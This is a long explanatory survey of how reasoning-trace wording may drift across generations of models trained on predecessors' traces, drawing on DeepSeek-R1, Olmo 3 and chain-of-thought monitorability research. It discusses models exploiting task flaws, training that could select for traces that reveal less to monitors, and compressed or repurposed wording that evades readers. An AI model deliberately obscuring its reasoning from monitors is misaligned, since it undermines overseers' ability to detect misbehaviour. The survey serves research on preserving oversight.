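# Drift in reasoning language when AI models are trained on earlier models' reasoning traces

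## The question and the ideas it depends on

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. Asked for the total of a shopping bill, the model might write that three notebooks at $4 each cost $12 and two pens at $2 each cost $4, then answer $16.

Developers improve reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and the reward often does not depend on how the reasoning is written. They also train new models on reasoning traces from earlier ones. Together, these practices form a loop. If one model's traces depart slightly from ordinary language, the next model may copy those departures and add its own, and so may the model after that. It is unclear whether this happens to a serious degree, and whether fresh human-written text would limit it. No published experiment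 appears to follow the whole loop over several generations, so for now any answer has to rely on studies of its parts.

Drift is the name for a change in the wording or word meanings of traces away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give it an exact form:

LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, P is the distribution of what people would write in response, π is the distribution of what the model writes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is large when the model gives very low probability to things people would say. Nobody can compute it without the full distribution of human language, which nobody has, so Sullivan and Koller instead measured legibility, or how well a human or another model can follow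 a trace. They showed other models the beginning of a trace and checked whether those models could guess the answer it would reach.

### The training steps

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm then makes everything in the successful attempts a little more likely, the wording of the trace included. For a programming problem, the check might consist of running the code against a set of tests. Many papers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. With z for the trace and y for the correct answer, the quantity that training raises is

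π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

The trace appears in the training objective only as a variable to sum over, so two traces that lead to the right answer equally often count the same, even if one is in plain English and the other is close to gibberish.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example texts supplied by the developer, raising the probability of each successive token (a word or a piece of one). If an example reads "so the notebooks cost $12", a model that expected another word after "the" becomes more likely to predict "notebooks" there. Training therefore makes the model's writing more like the examples, whatever they are like. Sullivan and Koller prove that fine-tuning on a fixed dataset can move a model only a finite distance from human language, but the maximum distance depends on the dataset, and in the loop the dataset changes with every generation.

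Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning of a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. For example, a developer might have a large model solve ten thousand algebra problems and then train a smaller model to reproduce the working and the answers.

Midtraining has no widely agreed definition, as *OctoThinker* (2025) notes in a discussion that lists the use of large amounts of synthetic data among the stage's aims. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining, when a model learns from a vast general corpus, and the later, narrower stages. The data is more specialised than in pretraining, with some general text still mixed in. An example would be a few hundred billion tokens of code, mathematics and worked solutions, some of them traces from an earlier model. Developers have good reason to include the stage. In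 *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested it on synthetic reasoning problems with a fixed computing budget, and found that midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training.

### One turn of the loop

A developer rewards a model for right answers, then has it write reasoning traces for a large set of problems. The developer typically keeps the traces that end in a correct answer and sometimes discards those that read badly. The developer then adds the selected traces to a successor's midtraining or fine-tuning data and rewards the successor for right answers too. One pass through this sequence is a generation. The recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains a version of it. *Open Weight Training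 Practices and Implications for CoT*, a survey of models whose developers publish the trained parameters, found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning is common.

Wording can change at two points in each round of training. During reinforcement learning, the model may develop departures from ordinary language that no earlier model had. The amount of these new departures is the new drift, r. During fine-tuning, the student may keep some fraction of the departures in its teacher's traces, and that fraction is the carry-over rate, s. An anchor is anything in training that pulls the traces back toward ordinary language. Selection for correct answers is not obviously an anchor, because an oddly worded trace passes as long as its answer is right.

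### Four kinds of departure

People often mean different things by "strange traces", and the kind of strangeness affects how likely a student model is to copy it and how easily a filter could catch it.

The most troublesome kind of drift is the use of ordinary words in new senses. In an early demonstration, *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained one model to describe a picture and a second to pick that picture out of a pair, with a reward when the second chose correctly. One version of the describing model came to use "tree" for the ground. In another test, the describing model could only choose among captions that people had written, so every message was fluent and true of the picture. Even so, when training also adjusted how both models processed images, the partner model chose correctly 96% of the time and human readers only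 88%. One message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human could only guess, while the partner model had learned to infer more from the sentence than its ordinary meaning. The study calls this pragmatic drift, and a check on grammar or vocabulary would miss it. In reasoning models the known cases are milder. Sullivan and Koller show a small model conflating the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, and 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, points to OpenAI's o3 writing "watchers" for people who might be reading its trace.

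Clipped shorthand drops articles and connecting words and uses private abbreviations. As an example of the style that users associate with Anthropic's Claude models, Sullivan and Koller give "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" in place of "Only owners can merge." *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares such shorthand to the notes people keep for themselves, which nobody else could read. A reader who knows the context can often work out what the shorthand means. Even so, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists the compression of traces as one of the ways models become harder to monitor.

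Some traces mix human languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a model that switches from English to Chinese for a sentence about multiples of 60, then back, and reports more mixing on harder tasks. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, identify outcome-based reinforcement learning as the training stage that produces mixing in Chinese-English models. Restricting a model to one language lowered its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 5.6 percentage points. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too. Translating a mixed trace restores its meaning, so mixing is probably weak evidence that traces are becoming unreadable, though it is easy to count.

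Meaningless repetition, as when o3 writes "illusions" or "disclaim" many times in the middle of a problem, differs from a more ordinary failure in which the sentences make sense but the argument goes round in circles. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compares a teacher that spots a mistake and moves on with a student that repeatedly derives the same contradiction. The student seems to have learned imperfectly how the teacher moves on; it did not copy the loop from the teacher's handling of the problem. Repetition in a student is therefore poor evidence of inheritance by itself.

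### Inheritance, accumulation and compounding

The worry about the loop bundles together three claims, and evidence for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one.

Inheritance means that a student shows departures that were present in its teacher's traces. A clean test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same solved problems, one copy on the drifted traces and the other on plain-English versions. Any difference in wording before further reinforcement learning would come from the traces. Departures also tend to be idiosyncratic. Sullivan and Koller found signs that separate reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model drift in different directions. So if a student and its teacher share a peculiar usage that independent runs lack, the student probably copied it.

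Accumulation means that departures grow over the generations, which inheritance alone does not imply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher's traces contain 10 odd usages per thousand words and the student writes 4 after fine-tuning, a carry-over rate of 0.4. If the student's own reinforcement learning adds 3 more, it ends at 7, below its teacher. With a carry-over rate of 0.9, it would end at 12. An experiment could support accumulation by showing that measured drift rises over several generations under one fixed recipe, and by including a comparison chain in which every generation starts from human-written text. Without the comparison, the rise could be due to longer reinforcement learning or harder problems in the later generations. Accumulation also differs from model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when developers train models repeatedly on model-written data, because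 traces could grow stranger while the answers kept improving.

The strongest claim is that drift compounds, meaning that the more drift a model inherits, the more new drift it adds during its own training. Researchers could test this without a long chain of models by giving identical reinforcement learning to a heavily drifted student and a lightly drifted one, then measuring how much further each one drifts. If both drift further by the same amount, drift may accumulate over generations, but it does not compound.

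There is some reason to take compounding seriously. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes midtraining as the stage that instils habits, such as checking and backtracking, which reinforcement learning later amplifies. It cites *OctoThinker*'s finding that one reinforcement-learning recipe worked well on Qwen models, whose midtraining was rich in reasoning, and failed on Llama models, which lacked such midtraining. Reinforcement learning might amplify odd wording in the same way, since the more often a model already produces a strange phrase, the more chances the algorithm has to reward it. But checking and backtracking help solve problems, and a strange phrase may not, so the analogy is suggestive at best.

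### Why legibility matters

Drift matters in practice mainly because developers use traces to watch for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, research groups and government, sets out the case for this monitoring. An automated monitor reads the trace and flags suspicious passages so that someone can block or review the action. This works surprisingly often, because models that exploit a flaw in a task tend to write something like "Let's hack" first.

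Korbak and colleagues give a two-part argument for expecting monitoring to work on dangerous tasks. The first part concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Computation for each token runs upward through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this does not ensure that anyone can understand the trace. The second part is therefore that pretraining on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do. Drift could weaken that tendency without changing the architecture, so a model could still need its trace long after a monitor can no longer read it.

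Korbak and colleagues name four things that could erode monitoring:

- More outcome-based reinforcement learning could move traces away from legible English. Under earlier methods, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged.
- Developers may grade the trace directly, for its length or style for instance, which could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches decisions.
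- Pressure can arrive indirectly. Training the final answers to look good may alter the traces too, because the same parameters produce both. Developers who use a monitor to find and repair flaws in training tasks may also, over successive runs, end up selecting for traces that reveal less.
- New architectures might carry out long reasoning in internal vectors, with no words at all.

The list does not include training successors on earlier models' traces, but this practice bears on the first item. Korbak and colleagues rely on each model starting with a habit learned from human text. If an earlier model's wording has become less human-like, training on its traces could pass that change on to the next model from the start.

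This concern has since grown. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), drawing on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that oversight depends on contingent properties of current systems, including human-readable reasoning, and that many of these properties are likely to erode. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. The loop of training models on earlier models' traces combines these two, although a model's control over its trace is a different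 property from the trace's legibility.

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and a readable trace can still be unfaithful. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three tests. If the model still answers correctly with the trace removed, the trace may be a justification after the fact. If meaningless filler works as well as the trace, the model is doing the reasoning internally. Both can happen when the trace is in flawless English, so neither result is much evidence about drift. The third test is to paraphrase the trace, changing the words but keeping their ordinary meaning. If the reasoning then breaks down, the model was relying on something in the original wording beyond its ordinary meaning, and a fluent trace may be less legible than it looks.

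## How rewarding only the answer lets the wording change

Outcome-based reinforcement learning grades each attempt with a single number, but the resulting update touches every token of the trace. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, treats the attempts at one problem as a group and turns the reward r_i of attempt i into an advantage, which measures how that attempt did relative to its group:

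A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Leaving out some safeguards against overly large steps, training then changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = (η / N) · Σ_i Σ_t A_i · ∇ log π(o_{i,t} | q, o_{i,<t})

Here q is the problem, o_{i,t} is token t of attempt i, η is the step size and N is the number of tokens in the group. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely at that point. The advantage has no index t, so every token in an attempt gets the same weight, whether it corrects an arithmetic slip or is a stray "indeed". That weight is positive whenever the answer was right.

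Training also reinforces wrong and irrelevant tokens in successful attempts, which Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, call positive-credit contamination. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in a small Qwen model's successful attempts over its first 50 updates, and counted between 1,942 and 3,119 such tokens at the checkpoints they examined. When they reduced the credit for tokens that the model had considered very unlikely, its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8%, which suggests that some of the text that standard training reinforces is unhelpful. The count covers mistakes and detours, so it would miss wording that is odd but harmless.

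It does not follow that every token in a successful trace ends up more likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured token probabilities before and after single updates and found that nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own attempt's advantage. The reason is that tokens share parameters. To a first approximation, the change for token j is

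Δ log p_j ≈ (η / N) · ( A_j ‖g_j‖² + Σ_{k≠j} A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ )

where g_j is the token's gradient. The first term is the token's own push and the sum is the spillover from all the others. Spillover is large mainly between two occurrences of the same token, both of which the model had thought unlikely. If a word turns up equally in right and wrong attempts, the pushes mostly cancel. What survives for a word u is

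S_u = Σ_i A_i · m_{i,u}

where m_{i,u} measures how strongly u features in attempt i. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, this sum reflects the covariance between success and the presence of the word. A word gains when it is more common in right attempts than in wrong ones, for whatever reason.

### How a pointless word spreads

Suppose a model opens a quarter of its solutions with "behold", which has no effect on the answer. It attempts a problem eight times and gets four right, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Two of the eight contain "behold". If one of these is right and the other wrong, their advantages sum to 0 and the word's frequency doesn't change. In 3 out of 14 such groups, both will be right by chance, and their advantages sum to 2. If a single adjustable number, the log-odds of writing "behold", controls the choice of opening,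 and the step size is an unrealistically large 2, the update adds 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 to the log-odds. The word then goes from 25% of openings to about 35%.

Bad luck is equally likely and would lower the word's probability to about 17%, so on average the probability doesn't change. But after a lucky update, the next one starts from 35%, and nothing pushes the probability back to where it began. Real training uses far smaller steps and hundreds of attempts at a time, which slows this random drift but doesn't reverse it.

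A word's association with a successful method can increase its use more than luck can. Suppose the model uses a careful method half the time and a hasty one otherwise, and writes "behold" in 40% of careful solutions and 10% of hasty ones, which is again a quarter overall. Training favors the careful method because it succeeds more often. By the time the model uses that method in 90% of solutions, "behold" appears in 37%, even though the word itself never helped solve a problem. This growth should recur in every run from the same starting model, but in this example it can't go past 40% unless something strengthens the link between the word and the method.

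Training on wrong attempts as well as correct ones holds back some of this growth. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on correct attempts, template and formatting tokens dominated the gains. When they included wrong attempts, the gains shifted toward words that carry the reasoning. A developer who fine-tunes the next model only on correct traces also removes this restraint, so the student probably learns "behold" at whatever rate it appears in those traces.

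### Gibberish that earns a reward

*CWM* (2025), a paper on a coding model from Meta, is the primary source for the claim that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish. Gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it declines early in training. It can increase later if some attempts that contain it succeed and the algorithm reinforces them. Meta's researchers saw this especially in long software-engineering tasks, where the model reads files and runs commands over many rounds. In attempts this long, the model can easily produce some gibberish without spoiling the final patch.

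To fix this, they rejected any attempt containing a token that was both rare in general and extremely improbable at that point (less than about one chance in 950,000), which stopped the increase. This filter would not catch an ordinary word used in a new sense, because the word isn't rare, and it stops being improbable once the model regularly uses it that way.

*CWM* shows that individual attempts can contain gibberish and still pass. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides a clearer case of scores holding up while the reasoning trace deteriorates. It trained models to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Reinforcement learning mostly restored accuracy, but one model's reasoning became incoherent partway through training and then stopped altogether, while the model kept earning rewards for its answers and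 format. Models first fine-tuned on reasoning traces kept reasoning coherently under the same algorithm. This is only one task, but it suggests that the traces a model starts from can stabilize its wording as well as distort it.

### What the reference model holds in place

Many versions of the algorithm penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of itself from the start of the stage. In simplified form, training then maximizes

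E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective gives each trace o a probability

π*(o | q) ∝ π_ref(o | q) · exp(r(o) / β)

Two correct traces have the same reward, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. If a quarter of the reference model's correct solutions open with "behold", so do a quarter of the ideal model's. In principle, the KL term therefore prevents a word from becoming more common by luck, but a word that was already more common among correct traces than among wrong ones still gains share as the wrong ones disappear.

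In practice the KL penalty can be very weak. For R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek set β to 0.001. Under the simplified objective, the typical trace of such a model could be e^100 times as likely as it was under the reference, and the penalty would be only 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that periodic replacement balances exploration against stability. Replacing the reference limits how fast the wording can change, but not how far. Meta's researchers dropped the KL penalty from CWM's training altogether, after finding another way to keep the model's outputs varied.

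Across generations, which model serves as the reference may matter more than β. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference, which has usually already been trained on its predecessor's traces. If a student has picked up "behold" from its teacher, its reference writes "behold" too, so the penalty discourages a return to ordinary wording just as it discourages further drift.

### Four explanations of odd wording

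Researchers disagree about why wording becomes odd, and the disagreement affects what a successor could inherit.

One explanation is that wording drifts aimlessly because nothing rewards ordinary language. If so, the odd usages should not improve accuracy or brevity, and separate runs should drift in different directions. Sullivan and Koller's results weakly support the second prediction. Because the usages would be arbitrary, one shared by two models would be a good sign of inheritance.

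*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, argues that many patterns in traces correlated with success at some point in training and stayed after they stopped being useful, if they ever were. The post draws on experiments by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who trained a model to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Reinforcement learning tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often if mentioning it had correlated positively with right answers before training, and less often if the correlation had been negative. The covariance formula predicts both results.

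The explanation predicts that the model does not need the leftover reasoning, but the evidence for this is mixed. The trained loan model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When forced to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would score about 50%, the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over guessing, and some of that loss may have occurred because the reasoning helped it apply the rule. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds support from other tasks. On a geometry task, training a small Qwen model lowered both how well the trace supported the answer and how much the answer depended on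 the trace.

A student model could easily pick up leftover tokens, since fine-tuning copies useless tokens as readily as useful ones. These leftovers should also be the easiest kind of wording change to remove without harming performance.

If a developer deducts reward for long traces, the wording should become compressed, with useless words disappearing and the remaining forms taking fewer tokens. Training can also favor brevity without an explicit penalty, because an attempt that reaches the length limit before answering earns no reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests this as a possible reason why one OpenAI model dropped words like "the" and "is".

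In 2026, 1a3orn tested the compression idea on DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training included both a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. The test used puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces became more clipped as they went on, with fewer forms of "to be" and fewer spaces after punctuation. The model also abbreviated the animals' names, but this saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while their abbreviations, "Dg" and "Fs", are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one token. A 92-token passage in the model's shorthand came to 89 tokens when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

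This counts against the view that length penalties are producing an efficient private code. It is weaker evidence against compression in general, since leaving out verbs does save tokens, and it covers only one model and a short passage. 1a3orn prefers the explanation that the model is imitating the many hurried human notes in its pretraining data, and falls back on that style when working through a problem. People shorten "Dog" to "Dg" to save a keystroke, regardless of how many tokens the result takes.

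The Chinese fragments in traces suggest the same thing. 1a3orn discusses one containing 也不知到, which is meaningless as written but is one character away from 也不知道, "also don't know". The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced dào, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so the error presumably began with a person who did. The result would look the same whether the model was trained on human text containing the error or on traces into which an earlier model had copied it.

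Imitation and compression can work together, with the length penalty favoring brevity and human notes supplying the form. Both also make it harder to tell whether one generation inherited its style from another, because two generations might share a clipped style if both faced a length penalty or learned from the same human notes. Imitation does not easily explain the stranger vocabulary of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which 1a3orn treats separately.

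### A model trained without example traces

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with no example traces, so it shows the effect of reward alone unusually directly. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting tags around its reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on both languages.

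A set of ten reflective words, including "wait", "however" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to reconsider its work, which is plausible. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and traces became much longer, so part of the surge may come from the higher limit. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while the later R1 wrote "I" more often after training on examples that used it.

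These are changes in how often R1-Zero used words and languages it already had, with no sign of new meanings. That fits the update rule, which can reinforce only what the model already sometimes writes. R1-Zero is weak evidence for stranger changes, such as new meanings. Outside reports of gibberish from the R1 family also call for caution, because *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* traced much of the gibberish an earlier study had found in R1 to a faulty hosting service.

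A smaller DeepSeek experiment is more directly relevant to the loop. The company applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from cleaned-up traces. Without a reward for staying in one language, the model's language consistency gradually worsened, so the clean start did not reduce the new drift, r, to zero.

### Evidence that reward can make traces more informative

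Outcome-based training does not always make traces harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), researchers trained two small models for 800 steps with rewards for accuracy and format only. They planted hints in problems and asked a monitor, reading only the trace, whether the hint had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1 by multiplying the rate at which it correctly detected influence by the rate at which it correctly found none. The score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data, then changed by between −0.04 and +0.09 over the remaining 500. Using the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps somewhat inflates the early gains, but they appeared with every type of training data.

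Diverse data and instruction-following tasks helped most, while hard problems helped least. Training on problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts left the average score at 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems. This is a concern for stronger models, because their developers cannot rely on easy problems. If every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

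Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to the model giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. They do not attribute the gains to the answer relying more on the trace, because the answer's attention to the trace tended to be lower where the score was higher. But in a separate test, they altered the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. For one of the two models, the results on most tasks correlated closely with the score. For the other, the link was less consistent, and the researchers warn that the score could give a false sense of monitorability. The score also does not measure drift, since a trace in peculiar wording could still reveal that the model had used a hint.

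Both models had learned from long reasoning traces before the experiment began, so training was probably concentrating them on patterns they already had. This narrowing could help or hurt a successor. If the patterns are in plain English, the successor gets more consistent plain English to learn from, but if they include an odd phrase, that phrase will also appear more consistently.

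## How one model's traces become the next model's training data

*DeepSeek-R1* describes in unusual detail how traces were passed from one model to another. DeepSeek wanted to keep the reasoning ability of R1-Zero, whose traces mixed languages and were hard to read, in a model that ordinary users would like. R1-Zero wrote training traces for an intermediate model, which then wrote training traces for R1, so R1 was two generations away from R1-Zero by its release.

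### The readable starting examples

DeepSeek first had R1-Zero write multiple solutions to each of several thousand problems. It kept solutions with a correct answer and a readable format, using simple rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more, which people checked. DeepSeek also had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, polish the text, instructing it to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

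This stage has the best chance of removing drift, because people read the rewritten examples. But V3, which edited R1-Zero's traces, was not entirely independent of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's own fine-tuning data for mathematics, code and logic came from an internal R1 model. If V3 had picked up a mannerism from that model, it would probably have left the same mannerism in R1-Zero's traces. There is no evidence that this happened, and the human check makes it less likely.

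DeepSeek fine-tuned its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the cleaned examples. The resulting model, Dev1, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. The rewriting may also have lowered it, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond "current human priors". Separating the two explanations would require fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on the same number of unedited traces.

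### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek next applied reinforcement learning to Dev1, which produced a model called Dev2. To stop the languages from mixing again, it added a second reward to the one for correct answers:

R_language = (words of the trace in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

Suppose the target language is English and a 1,000-word trace contains 50 Chinese words. Its language reward is 0.95, compared with 1 for an all-English trace. This difference is small next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but it can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and four are entirely in English while four are 5% Chinese, the English ones get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. Training then penalizes the mixed traces as strongly as it would normally penalize a wrong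 answer. If half the attempts are wrong, the same 50 words change the advantage by only about 0.1. The language reward should therefore have more effect on problems the model already solves reliably than on hard ones.

DeepSeek measured how the language-consistency reward affected performance, using the same 7-billion-parameter model whose consistency had worsened without it. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout training. Its mathematics score stayed about the same and its coding score fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces.

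The reward constrains only which language a trace is written in. A trace can get the full reward even if it repeats "disclaim" fifty times, is full of private abbreviations that pass as English, or uses "watchers" in a sense nobody else does. New drift of these kinds could therefore enter at this stage without penalty.

### Eight hundred thousand examples

To train the next model, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from Dev2 for each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. When a simple rule could not grade an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. Because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", DeepSeek also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Evidently, a clean start and a language reward had not kept every trace readable.

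About 200,000 more examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for these. For some, it had V3 write out its reasoning before the answer.

The whole set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, over 90% of them in mathematics and code. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly a hundred working years to read it. People carefully edited the first few thousand examples, but they could not do the same for a set this large, and DeepSeek describes only automatic filters for the 600,000 reasoning traces. These filters remove some visible kinds of drift, but not ordinary words used in new senses.

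### Going back to the base

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, points out that the next stage "starts anew" from V3-Base rather than continuing from Dev2. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times, and called the result Dev3.

The restart discards everything Dev2 had learned except what its traces can teach. An odd habit that appeared mainly in failed or messy attempts therefore had little chance of reaching Dev3, but a habit common in tidy, correct solutions would have been in the training data many thousands of times.

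Training on text transferred skill very well. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above Dev2's 74.0%, although it had no reinforcement learning of its own. The competition is small and Dev3 also learned from other data, so the four-point gain means little, but clearly not much mathematical ability was lost. These scores don't show whether wording transfers as well.

DeepSeek trained Dev3 into R1 with a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, again using the language reward, along with models trained to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model evaluated only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the harmlessness model evaluated the trace as well. So this stage could add new drift, and it put some direct pressure on what the traces contained. DeepSeek had to make sampling less random than in the earlier stage because more random sampling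 produced incoherent text.

### The smaller models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It gave them no reinforcement learning, so their new drift, r, is zero. If one of them has a verbal habit that its base lacked, the habit almost certainly came from the examples. This makes the models convenient for measuring the carry-over rate, s. The Llama models are especially useful because another company trained their base, which makes it less likely that student and teacher share a habit by coincidence.

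Developers have a strong incentive to train models on other models' traces. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without using another model's traces, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The version fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples reached 72.6% and cost far less to train.

Other groups soon did the same with R1's public outputs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the fine-tuning datasets they built, which mostly pair mathematics and coding problems with R1 traces whose answers had passed a check. Some of these datasets draw on one another. Many student models could therefore have picked up the same habit from R1, and two models from unrelated developers might share a turn of phrase as a result.

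### Traces in midtraining

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, took in reasoning traces earlier in training than R1 did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute pretrained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on 100 billion more, including thinking traces to prepare it for later stages. The fine-tuning data for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, contains more synthetic examples with long traces. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. Drift in the borrowed traces could pass to Olmo 3 at midtraining and again at fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning could add more.

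The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions of the model from every stage of training. Anyone who finds a strange phrase in the model's reasoning can search the training text for it and check at which stage the model began to use it. For most commercial models, only the developer could do this.

The release also includes RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning in between. Their base model had already been trained on thinking traces during midtraining, so they are not a clean comparison group for studying inheritance. A clean comparison would have to start from a version saved before midtraining.

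### From one commercial model to its successor

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes companies mixing traces from successful attempts into a later model's pretraining data, or into the examples that prepare it for reinforcement learning. It does not tie this account to any particular company.

Anthropic states on its Alignment Science blog that existing models help develop future ones, including by generating training data, but it does not specifically mention reasoning traces. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* reports that Anthropic said it stopped directly rewarding the content of traces starting with Claude 4.5, but still fine-tuned those models on earlier models' traces before reinforcement learning. This report is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than DeepSeek's description of its own training recipe.

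If the commenter is right, inheritance may have kept the Claude models' traces readable. One commenter suggests that a good starting point kept the traces legible through reinforcement learning. Another thinks that the earlier models' traces were legible because Anthropic had put pressure on them, and that later models inherited this legibility. On both views the old traces shaped the new ones, but on the second, readability is poor evidence that the traces are informative, since a model under that kind of pressure may learn to write what the grader likes.

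Such pressure can also arise by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic had later used traces from these models as training text, the error could have affected successors whose own training didn't have it.

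### Learning from a rival's model

A company can also train on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission, which the industry calls adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies reasoning traces as a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank, discusses the practice in the context of the shortage of computing power that US export controls have caused in China.

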